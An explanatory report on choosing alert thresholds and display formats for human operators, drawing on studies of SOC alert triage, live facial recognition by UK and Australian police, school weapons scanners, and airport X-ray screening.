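Chowdhury and Tanvir applied the formula to alerts in their simulated SOC. They set the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false alarm, which makes t* 1 ÷ 11, or 0.0909. They trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest (which combines many decision trees), on a public benchmark of network traffic. They then tested three rules for escalating an alert to further investigation.

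| Classifier | Escalate at | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated probability 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
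| Random forest | Calibrated probability 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The low threshold cut the total cost about sixfold for one classifier and fifteenfold for the other. This was to be expected, since the cost formula penalizes misses and a low threshold avoids them. The winning rule also differs from the others in both calibration and threshold, so we cannot tell from the results how much calibration contributed. Chowdhury and Tanvir could have separated the two effects by applying the 0.0909 threshold to the raw scores. They also had the winning rule escalate every "high uncertainty" alert, but this could never change a decision, because that label starts at a probability of 0.45 and the rule already escalates everything above 0.0909.

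The larger gap is that the simulation used the three rules in place of human operators. The 0.7 rule represented analysts who trust confident-looking scores too much, but nobody had observed analysts using that cutoff on this display. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work.

It is therefore unproven that analysts would follow such a recommendation. At a probability of 10%, the screen would show that an alert is very probably harmless and recommend escalating it anyway. Some analysts would resist, and more might do so after the first few thousand false alarms. The simulation did not establish that 10 to 1 is the right ratio for any particular SOC. The low threshold also did best at ratios between 5 to 1 and 20 to 1, but with the same traffic and the same rules, which always followed the recommendation.

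### Stricter thresholds leave harder mistakes

A threshold determines how many and which of the machine's mistakes a person sees. In face recognition, raising the threshold removes false matches between people who look only vaguely alike. The remaining false matches are between people who look very alike, and humans find these difficult too.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how difficult it is for people to detect false matches made by face recognition algorithms. For each of four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy, they found pairs of different people that the algorithm would wrongly match at three ranges of security setting. They showed pairs to 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs chosen with one algorithm, made up of three false matches from each range and three genuine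 matches, on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. The volunteers did not see what the algorithm had decided.

| Share of different-person pairs that the algorithm matches | False matches that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 (least strict) | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
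| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 (strictest) | 21% | 1.24 |

The middle figure of 10% follows from the published sensitivity and response bias. At the strictest setting, the share of false matches that reviewers caught fell from 91.5% to 79%, and the share they let through more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues misstate this result in their discussion, where they write that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

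A stricter threshold still prevents more false matches. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. If it falsely matches 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table reviewers would accept about 88 of them. If it falsely matches 1 in 100,000, it produces 10, and reviewers would accept two or three. The stricter threshold cuts the system's false matches a hundredfold, but it cuts the number that reviewers also accept only thirty- or fortyfold. A planner who assumed that reviewers accept 8.5% of false matches at every threshold would expect them to accept fewer than one at the stricter setting.

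The reviewers' much more common mistake was missing genuine matches, of which they recognised only 67%. If officers did as badly with a system that has a hit rate of 89%, they would correctly accept alerts for only about 60% of the wanted people who walked past. That estimate is probably too low. Nine of every 12 pairs in the experiment showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different", whereas 20 of the 22 alerts at Wood Green were correct. Officers also know that the system has raised an alert, which may make them more willing to accept both true and false matches. On the other hand, the photographs in the experiment were much better than the images from a street camera.

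A force choosing a threshold should measure the misses and false alerts that remain after human review at each setting it is considering. It should compare products the same way. At the strictest setting, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms but 24% and 29% from the others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

### Why 0.6 and 55 are not on the same scale

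Facial recognition thresholds are on different scales depending on the supplier. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use live facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, whose similarity scores run from 0 to 1, according to Computer Weekly. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police moved from a minimum of 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales also uses 0.64, and its officers must give a full rationale to go lower. Essex Police, which uses software from Corsight AI, has had a threshold of 55 since August 2024. A third supplier's product, tested by the National Physical Laboratory (2025), has thresholds in the thousands, such as 3981.

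The Essex threshold of 55 and the London threshold have no common unit, so reading 55 as 0.55 does not show that Essex is laxer than London. Each product turns a face into a list of numbers and uses its own formula to score how close two lists are. A supplier could square every score, so that 0.6 became 0.36, and if it squared the threshold too, the system would produce exactly the same alerts. A threshold indicates how strict a system is only once somebody has measured the hit rate and false alarm rate at that threshold.

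The UK's National Physical Laboratory has done this for both products, with the same volunteers and the same street footage. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for NEC, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) reports those for Corsight. Each passer-by's chance of a false match rises roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so the last column shows results for both products with a list of 10,000.

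| Product and threshold | Hit rate | False alerts in the test | False alerts with a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC at 0.6 | 89% | 1 in 6,000 people (watchlist of 10,000) | 1 in 6,000 |
| Corsight at 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 people (watchlist of 18,000) | about 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, Essex's setting is, if anything, the stricter of the two. The difference could easily be chance, because even with watchlists of about 180,000 faces, only seven volunteers set off false alerts at 0.6 on NEC's scale and only three at 55 on Corsight's.

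Mansfield's report recommends a threshold of 0.6 or above, although Biometric Update reports that the laboratory recommends 0.64. The report recommends this because at 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones set off false alerts. There were no false alerts at 0.64 and above, but the test had only a few hundred volunteers, so false alerts could still occur on the street. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that in the year to September 2025, when the Metropolitan Police was using 0.64, its system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black. Ten cases are too few to settle whether the system is biased, particularly without knowing who walked past the cameras, but a test with no false alerts cannot settle it either.

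Essex Police made the mistake of copying a threshold from one product to another. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the force wrote in an impact assessment that it would use "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts fair across groups. The figure came from tests of NEC's software, which Essex does not use.

The same threshold can produce different hit rates, even with a single product. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, using paid actors, found that Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, against 89% in the National Physical Laboratory's test. The laboratory's figure ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and day. A force needs to measure the hit rate at its own sites, because a published figure could be far too high.

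Essex has since published its reasons for staying at 55. In Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advises that lowering the threshold to 51 would gain 1.7% in identifications, which is not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms. If the 1.7% is a share of wanted people and the 0.23% is a share of everybody else, the extra false alerts would far outnumber the extra identifications, because so few people in a crowd are wanted. In a crowd of 30,000 that includes 20 wanted people, the lower threshold would find about one more of them every three operations and add 69 false alerts at each operation, or about 200 per extra person found. If the 0.23% was measured with the test's watchlist of 180,000, that figure would fall to about 20 for a more usual watchlist of 18,000. Either way, the advice depends on a judgement about how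 many false alerts an extra identification is worth, which would be easier to debate if Essex stated it as a ratio.

### What a stream of false alerts does to people

People who have met many false alerts respond to later ones more slowly, or not at all. This "cry wolf" effect contradicts the assumption made so far, that operators will respond to the thousandth alert as carefully as to the first. A related problem, the low-prevalence effect, affects people searching for the targets themselves. When targets are rare, searchers stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting one, so they miss a larger share than when targets are common.

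Signal detection theory shows how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose a screener quickly checks the 239 low-band bags with a d′ of 2 and at first flags 84% of real items and 16% of harmless bags. After weeks of finding nothing, the screener wants more evidence before flagging a bag and now flags 50% of real items and 2% of harmless bags, which is still a d′ of 2. Needless searches drop from about 38 a day to 5, the queue moves faster, and the screener is right more often than before. But the chance of missing the one real item rises from 16% to 50% without anyone noticing. Some checkpoints insert images of artificial threats partly to keep targets from becoming too rare.

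School entrances in Baltimore are an extreme case. Baltimore City's school system has Evolv weapons scanners in 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, people walk through them about 14,000 times each morning and set off an alert roughly 30% of the time. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 155 per school, nearly all of them for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found one BB gun in the school year of the CBS report and no weapons the year before.

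An earlier trial in six schools found more weapons. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reports about 73,000 scans, 17,500 alerts and 10 weapons. The article, citing the district's communications director, says that 1% of alerts led to weapons, but these figures give about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,750. By the cost formula, checking a bag is still worthwhile if missing a weapon is worse than about 1,750 needless checks, as most parents would probably say it is. But the formula does not count how repeated checks affect the person making them. Someone who has opened hundreds of bags and found hundreds of laptops will expect, almost always correctly, to find another laptop.

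An alert from such a scanner is also weak evidence. Even if the scanners caught every weapon, their 30% alert rate means that an alert would multiply the odds of a weapon by only about 3, compared with 30 at the checkpoint.

The district's chief of staff told the city council that the scanners seem to act as a deterrent, since they find so few weapons. That may be true, but the scanners would also find few weapons if they were missing them. A councilman at the same hearing cited a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in several schools.

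False alerts take time to check, and they can also leave other areas unwatched. An article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on AI failures, quotes a principal who called the first day with Evolv scanners "probably the least safe day". Staff were searching almost every child by hand, so the safety officers were not watching the halls and the other entrances. The checkpoint calculation would account for this with a higher C_FP.

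SOC analysts have the same problem on a larger scale. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the 24,000 or more network alerts a day could have revealed fewer than two successful attacks a year. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The last measure would be the most informative, but the research they cite for it relies on analysts' own impressions. They also describe how tired analysts cope, for instance by writing rules that silence a whole category of alerts.

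### Grouping, ranking and suppressing alerts

Besides raising the threshold, a team can shorten the queue by grouping alerts that seem to belong together, such as the 15 set off by a single vulnerability scanner, so that an analyst can judge them as one case. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, a system that groups alerts by the events that came before them and asks analysts to label each group once. In a test that included real company data, it cut analysts' workload by about 90%. A similar cut at the supercomputing centre would give its nine staff nearly two minutes per case instead of 11 seconds per alert.

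When grouped alerts share one label, a wrong label affects every alert in the group. An attacker's activity that resembles a routine backup could be labelled "harmless" along with the backup, and Ndichu and colleagues note that someone who knows the method could in theory inject events to cause this. Systems that summarise chains of events to save space can also hide a rare attack path.

Ranking keeps every alert but puts the most pressing first. At the checkpoint, searching the top 70 bags finds 8 of the 9 flagged items. Ndichu and colleagues argue that ranking by severity alone is inadequate, and that a ranking should also account for how important the affected machine is and how its user normally behaves. An organisation can do this only if it keeps a decent inventory. If more alerts arrive every day than analysts can read, they never reach the bottom of the list, and ranking in effect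 suppresses those alerts. Analysts can guard against this by spending a fixed part of each shift on alerts drawn at random from the bottom.

Suppression closes alerts before anyone sees them. Ndichu and colleagues give 2% as a typical limit on the share of real threats it may lose. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) aimed for zero. For each of four kinds of alert at a large company's SOC, they had a language model write and repeatedly revise its own triage instructions. They accepted a set of instructions only if it escalated every threat in a sample of 100 past alerts, then tested it on 150 later ones. Three of the four sets again caught every threat. The fourth caught 80.7%, so a SOC that relied on it would have closed about one in five threats without anyone seeing them.

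A perfect record on past alerts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for two of the four kinds of alert, the sample of 100 contained only eight or nine threats. A rule that misses 31% of threats would still catch eight out of eight about one time in 20. Threats and office routines also change, so a rule that was sound when tested can become unreliable.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose that people regularly check a sample of the alerts the system has closed, and that a single missed threat trigger a new round of revision. These checks will expose a rule that often closes real threats, but they are much worse at finding rare misses. If a rule has closed 10,000 alerts and five were real attacks, a random check of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

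## Choosing between a single alarm, graded alarms and automatic clearance

Once a checkpoint has set its thresholds, it can present the same results in several ways. A two-state alarm marks all 309 flagged bags alike. A likelihood alarm has three or more levels, each showing how likely a threat is. A continuous score rates each bag with a number. Automatic clearance passes the bags that the machine classifies as safe, and nobody looks at them. The choice affects what the screener has to do and which mistakes are hard to notice.

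| Display | What the screener still has to do | Errors that are hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state alarm | Work out which 9 of 309 identical alerts are real, and look at the unflagged bags | Real alerts that the screener dismisses, because those bags leave with their owners |
| Likelihood alarm | Decide how much effort each level deserves, and look at the unflagged bags | Threats at the low level, if screeners learn to skip it |
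| Continuous score | Choose a cut-off, bag by bag | Differences between screeners, as when one searches at 3% and another at 10% |
| Automatic clearance | Judge only the 309 flagged bags | The one item a day that the machine misses, which no screener gets a chance to catch |

US airports use automatic clearance for checked baggage. According to the US research laboratory LLNL, the explosives detection machine gives only an alarm or no alarm. The National Academies list the number of bags "immediately cleared" by the machine among the data the security agency can collect.

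Researchers use the term "automated decision" for two opposite designs. In the subway experiment described below, the machine hides the bags it classifies as safe from the screener. In the airport experiments, the machine sends every bag it flags to be searched, and a screener still looks at the rest.

### Why levels should help

Staff who search the 70 bags in the checkpoint's high and medium bands find 8 of the 9 flagged items. If they had only a two-state alarm, they would have to pick 70 of the 309 flagged bags at random and would find about 2.

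The levels in a likelihood alarm should also change how people respond to alerts. When people can't check alerts, they often act on about the same percentage of them as have proved real in the past, which is called probability matching. If 30% of alerts are real, they act on about 30%, and unless they have some way to tell which ones are real, they miss about 70% of the flagged threats. A likelihood alarm can give them one level reliable enough to act on every time. They may still neglect the lower levels, but a smaller share of those alerts are real.

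Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while using a display of four numbers to judge whether a signal was present. They also had either a two-state or a four-level alarm to help them. The four-level alarm improved their judgements only when the workload was high. The study had only four participants, so this result is weak evidence.

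In a larger experiment in Berlin, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) had sixty people calculate and place orders in a simulated chemical plant while a machine inspected a container every 8 seconds. Half had a two-state alarm that flagged 68 of every 100 containers. The other half had a three-level alarm that flagged the same containers but split them into 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, most of them false. Some people in each group could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

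| Response | Two-state alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture available: repaired the container | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Picture available: opened it first | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Picture available: repaired without looking | 1% | 63% | 1% |

People with the three-level alarm made fewer wrong decisions than the other group when neither had the picture, but both groups made equally few when they had it. The three-level group completed more orders correctly with or without the picture, presumably because they spent less time on alerts. That benefit would be smaller for a screener with no other task. An X-ray image also seldom resolves an alert as conclusively as the picture did.

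Outside security, *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) also found an advantage for three-state alarms over two-state alarms. Sixty students kept water level, flow and temperature steady on one screen while a second screen gave alarms for a broken steam line and a ruptured steam-generator tube. If they responded to an alarm, they saw the readings needed to diagnose the fault. The three-state alarm's "Alarm" message was right 90% of the time and its "Warning" message 10% of the time, while the two-state alarm was right 50% of the time.

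Students scored 0.92 at choosing which steam-line alarms to respond to when they had the three-state alarm and 0.47 when they had the two-state alarm, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison was hardly fair, though. Half of all cases were real faults, the two-state alarm never missed one, and half of its alarms were false. It must therefore have gone off in every case, so nobody could have used it to do better than chance.

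The diagnosis scores are better evidence, because both groups could base their diagnoses on the readings. Students with the three-state alarm scored 0.97 for the steam line, compared with 0.92 in the other group, and 0.76 for the tube, compared with 0.66. The tube's readings could be misleading when both faults occurred. The students tended to ignore "Warning" messages, so they looked at the readings less often.

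### A likelihood alarm that did worse than the machine alone

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared three displays in a simulated subway checkpoint. Graduate students had 9 seconds to decide whether each X-ray image showed a forbidden item such as a knife or a gun, and 30% did. They saw 100 images with each display:

- The two-state alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe".
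- The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the machine was less confident.
- Automatic clearance hid the "Safe" images, so that students only rechecked the ones marked "Danger".

Each student worked with a machine that was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of images, and knew which.

| Machine's reliability | d′ of the machine alone | d′ with the two-state alarm | d′ with the likelihood alarm | Threats hidden by automatic clearance |
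|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | not significantly different | 9 of 30 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | not significantly different | 6 of 30 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 1.87 | 3 of 30 |

At 90% reliability, people with the likelihood alarm did worse than the machine would have done alone. They had enough information to match its score of 2.56 by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe".

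Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. Confusion about the uncertain messages is unlikely to explain the result by itself, because only 16 images in 100 carried them. Someone who guessed at random on those 16 and followed the machine on the other 84 would still have scored about 2.4. To average 1.87, the students must have overruled some of the confident messages as well, or done worse than chance on the uncertain ones. Perhaps seeing uncertain messages on some images made the students doubt the confident messages on others, but the experiment did not test this.

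The experiment had only six people at each reliability level. The difference between the two alarms at 90% reliability was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but results from six students cannot show how large the effect would be among professional screeners. Zhou also excluded one person for being less accurate than the machine, which would tend to make the human results look better. The experiment is a good reason to test a likelihood alarm before installing it, and to compare the result with the machine's own performance.

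The evidence is much weaker for Zhou's broader advice, which is to use a likelihood alarm when the machine is less reliable and a two-state alarm or automatic clearance when it is more reliable. At 70% and 80%, neither alarm was significantly better. Students in the 70% group said in interviews that they wanted more information, but at 80% the two-state alarm got the highest trust ratings. Zhou did not calculate d′ for automatic clearance, because hiding images changes the task. Students with the 90% machine liked automatic clearance best, even though it hid a tenth of the forbidden items.

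The 30% share of threats matters too. With the 90% machine, "Danger" on the likelihood alarm was right 24 times in 27, or 89%. If only 1 bag in 1,000 held a threat, as at the checkpoint, the same message would be right less than 2% of the time, so screeners could not simply learn to trust it.

### What airport screeners do with an alarm

Experiments with professional screeners have mostly used two-state alarms for explosives, which put a red frame around a suspicious area of the X-ray image. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 screeners with three simulated systems in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020). According to *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, screeners followed 48% of the alerts in the system where half were real, and 28% and 32% in the two systems where 30% were real.

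The screeners followed real alerts more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random, although the pattern looks like probability matching. They were still not selective enough. With one system, which had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, they ignored about half of the correct alerts for bare explosives. These lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and can look like a harmless lump of organic material. The screeners also cleared most of the false alerts, which kept the queue moving.

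Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the task harder by hiding bombs inside laptops and other electronics. The machine flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the images without bombs. Of the 98 screeners in the analysis, some saw the electronics in separate trays with the machine's help, some inside packed bags with its help, and a comparison group in trays without help. The lower half of the table is calculated from the measured rates, assuming that a search always finds the bomb.

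| | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that screeners followed | 58% | 46% |
| False alerts that screeners followed | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners let through | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs found if screeners judge the alerts | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found if staff search every flagged bag | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless bags searched if screeners judge the alerts | 9% | 4% |
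| Harmless bags searched if staff search every flagged bag | 18% | 13% |

When screeners could overrule the machine, they found well under 75% of the bombs, the share that the machine flagged. Searching every flagged bag would roughly double the share of bombs found in packed bags but more than triple the number of needless searches. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger still recommend searching them all. Hügli and colleagues had recommended clear instructions for responding to alerts whenever fewer than half are real. In practice, this recommendation would cover almost every system that looks for rare threats.

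The same screeners relied on the machine both too little and too much. They rejected about half of its correct alerts and let through most of the bombs it had missed. Both problems were worse with packed bags, where screeners had more trouble seeing whether the machine was right.

Screeners add more to the machine's detection when the task is easier. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied 99 screeners who were looking for bombs, guns and knives. The machine again flagged 75% of the bombs, but these were not specially hidden in electronics, and the screeners found 90% to 93% of them. However, an alert for one kind of threat can draw attention away from another. When the machine marked a harmless object as an explosive in a bag that also held a knife, screeners were more likely to miss the knife. Knife detection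 differed by about 8 percentage points between groups.

Operators may often agree with an aid even when it does little to improve their detection. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested certified screeners and students searching for guns and knives, with or without an aid that never missed a target but gave some false or misplaced alerts. Screeners followed 76% of its alerts and students 58%. Yet the aid raised students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49, while screeners scored 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. Many screeners had probably spotted the gun or knife themselves and would have rejected the bag anyway. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never switched it on.

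### What automatic clearance saves and loses

Automatic clearance would save the checkpoint's screeners from looking at 9,691 unflagged bags a day, or about 13 hours of work at 5 seconds a bag. Of the bags they still looked at, 2.9% would contain a prohibited item, up from 0.1%, which might help them stay alert. But nobody would have a chance to notice the one item a day that the machine misses.

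The value of having screeners check unflagged bags depends on how often they find what the machine missed. In the experiment with hidden bombs, screeners caught 40% of unflagged bombs when the electronics were in trays and 18% when they were in bags. They also rejected about 9% and 3% of the harmless unflagged images, respectively. At those rates, checking the unflagged bags would catch one extra item every three to six days and lead to roughly 290 to 870 needless searches a day.

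If a search takes 5 minutes, viewing alone takes as much time as about 160 searches a day. Adding the needless searches and dividing by the share of items caught gives the equivalent of about 2,500 searches for each extra item caught, in both conditions. Looking at the unflagged bags is a waste of time if a miss is as bad as 200 needless searches, but clearly worthwhile if the item might be a bomb and missing one is as bad as 100,000. These rates come from a difficult test in which 1 image in 8 held a threat, so a checkpoint would need its own figures.

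Automatic clearance is safe only for the threats a machine was designed to detect. A bag cleared by an explosives detector may still contain a knife. CASRA advises screeners to keep checking unflagged bags even for explosives, because trained screeners can recognize some bombs that the machine misses. The same problem arises in a SOC when a tool that correctly closes alerts about familiar attacks is applied to a new kind of attack.

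Automatic clearance also makes it harder to learn what the machine misses. If a screener finds a knife in an unflagged bag, the machine has missed it, and several such finds may reveal a pattern. Under automatic clearance, the checkpoint has to rely mostly on planted test items instead, because random searches of unflagged bags rarely find anything.

### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people can check an alert explains part of the disagreement. In the chemical plant, the three-level alarm improved decisions about containers only for people without the picture. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010), 115 students looked for an abnormal shape among simulated cells. They all saw the cells and had no other task. Every aid improved performance, but the three graded aids were not significantly better than the two-state one. We should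 expect this result if levels mainly help by guiding people who can't check everything.

Graded alarms are more useful when tasks compete for the operator's attention. A SOC analyst with hundreds of alerts needs to know which to open first. A screener who must look at every image anyway has less use for alarm levels, unless they also determine how long to look or which bags to search.

A person who is much better than the machine at detecting threats can correct many of its mistakes, but one who is only about as good adds little and can easily make things worse. In Zhou's experiment, the gain over the machine alone for people using the two-state alarm fell from about 70% to 11% as the machine became more reliable. The reliability of each alarm level has to be considered separately, because most of a good machine's top-level alarms can still be false when threats are rare.

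Adding levels to an alarm does not necessarily lead people to make finer distinctions. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared four alarms in the same simulated plant, using 60 students who could not check the containers. All four alarms were based on a machine with a d′ of 1.7.

| Alarm | Share of alerts that were real, by level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state, low threshold | 43% | Lowest joint d′ |
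| Three-level | 88% and 29% | Not significantly better than the low-threshold alarm |
| Four-level | 88%, 50% and 18% | Better than the low-threshold alarm |
| Two-state, high threshold | 69% | Highest joint d′ and fewest misses |

The high-threshold alarm missed more faults than the others, but its users missed the fewest because they acted on its alerts instead of ignoring many of them. Most people with the four-level alarm in effect turned it into a two-state alarm with a higher threshold. Ten of the 14 ignored nearly all of the lowest warnings, and at least half acted on nearly all of the middle ones.

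The checkpoint could do the same by showing only its high band. Screeners would then see 20 alerts a day, 6 of them real, and would find 6 items if they followed every alert. If they saw all 309 alerts and followed 58% of the real ones, they would find about 5. But the high band is right only 30% of the time, compared with 69% for the plant's high-threshold alarm. When alerts were right 30% of the time, airport screeners followed less than a third of them. The checkpoint would therefore need a rule that staff search every high-band bag. With that rule, it could also keep the medium and low bands and give each its own response.

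None of these experiments tested a continuous score as a basis for individual decisions. A score contains more information than a few levels, but it requires each operator to choose a threshold. It seems better suited to sorting a queue, where the operator needs only the order.

### Which display to use

Nobody has tested all of these displays with professional operators and realistically rare threats, so the recommendations below are based on both the experiments and the checkpoint calculations. The wording and colour of the levels may also affect the results.

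| Conditions | Display to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert calls for the same action, and staff have time to carry it out | Two-state alarm, with a rule to act on every alert | Screeners free to overrule the machine rejected about half of its correct alerts for hidden bombs |
| Operators have other work or more alerts than they can check, and local data show that the levels differ clearly | Likelihood alarm with three levels | People in the simulated plant gave more attention to the likelier faults and got more other work done |
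| Operators cannot check the evidence and ignore many alerts | Two-state alarm with a higher threshold, if the extra machine misses are acceptable; otherwise four levels | Both led to better decisions than a low-threshold alarm in the simulated plant |
| The machine alone is about as accurate as the operators | Two-state alarm, until a trial shows that levels help | Zhou's students did worse than a 90% reliable machine when it had four messages |
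| Analysts work through a queue and choose what to open next | Continuous score to sort the queue, with a few levels on screen | Sorting uses the full score without asking each analyst to set a threshold |
| The machine covers every threat that matters, its misses are measured and tolerable, and looking at unflagged cases finds little | Automatic clearance, with planted tests and random checks | Screeners' time is better spent on flagged cases |
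| The machine looks for only some threats, or a single miss could be catastrophic | No automatic clearance; operators look at every case | A person may catch what the machine was not designed to find |

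## Choosing the numbers, words and colours on the screen

Once the people running a checkpoint have set its alert levels, they still have to decide what the screener reads on each alert. Four accurate figures could appear on an alert for a bag in the high band: the system finds 90% of prohibited items, it is right about 97% of bags, this bag's score is in the top 0.2%, and 30% of alerts like this one are real. Only the 30% is the chance that this bag holds a prohibited item.

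### Which number to show

Du and colleagues tested this choice on 60 university students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while checking photographs from simulated drones for a person, but could see only one task at a time. A detector called out "Danger" when it found a person, and 30% of trials included a person. Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, and was given one kind of figure about each detector.

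| What students knew | Less / more reliable detector | Silent trials they left unchecked | Total score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative predictive values | 54% and 92% / 78% and 97% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall reliability | 74% / 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 87% and 69% / 93% and 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

The correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector leaves unflagged. Students who knew this rate and the hit rate scored significantly lower than both other groups, by roughly 0.7 to 1 point. The published test statistics imply an effect size (partial eta squared) of about 0.18 for the total score and 0.28 for leaving silent trials unchecked. Researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large, but with about 20 students per group these estimates are imprecise.

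The more useful figures improved students' performance on the joystick task. Detection accuracy hardly differed between the groups because students with the less useful figures checked the photographs more often, but the circle drifted while they looked. Better figures should so help a guard with several jobs more than a screener who has to look at every image anyway. After an alert, the figures made no significant difference to how often students reported a threat without checking the photographs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for telling operators how rarely a threat is present when the machine gives no alert than for telling them how often its alerts are correct.

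Showing overall reliability worked about as well as showing predictive values in this experiment, but that result is unlikely to hold for rare threats. At the checkpoint, overall reliability is 97% although only 2.9% of alerts are real.

Du and colleagues review earlier experiments that are consistent with these findings. People trying to tell friend from foe with an imperfect identification aid relied on it more sensibly when they knew its positive predictive value. But when people searched simulated sonar returns, rings showing how likely a target was did not seem to help them tell targets from noise.

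### Per scan or per alert

A percentage can change greatly with its denominator. In 2026, police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the figures for the first three months, and the Western Australia Police Force's page *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures.

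| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The force published false alerts as a share of all scans and called the figure a sign of high accuracy. Passers-by can use it to judge how likely the cameras are to flag them by mistake. As at Wood Green, an officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is nearly 5,000 times as large.

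Even the 3.1% is an average over very different places. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face, one or two of those 15, about 10%, would have been wrong. Any figure on an officer's screen should come from deployments like the officer's own.

According to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, officers spoke to all nine people whom the system wrongly flagged and arrested none of them. If the force counted every wrong alert, the officers checking the screen caught none of these errors before an officer approached the person. The same article reports that Civil Liberties Australia proposed judging the system partly by how many of the 122 arrests lead to convictions. Convictions do not measure whether the alerts were correct, since a court can acquit a person whom the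 camera identified correctly. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* more usefully asks police to publish wrong alerts as a share of scans and of alerts, along with the interventions that followed.

### Percentages, counts and words

A screen can show the same probability as "30%" or as "about 6 in 20 alerts like this are real". Du and colleagues cite studies in which people reasoned more accurately with counts, but they gave the students in their own study percentages and left the comparison for later work. Counts help most when people have to combine a hit rate with a base rate themselves. If the screen already shows the predictive value, operators don't have to do that calculation, so the benefit will probably be smaller. A count still makes clear what the 30% is a share of, and "6 of the last 20" also shows how little data the estimate rests on.

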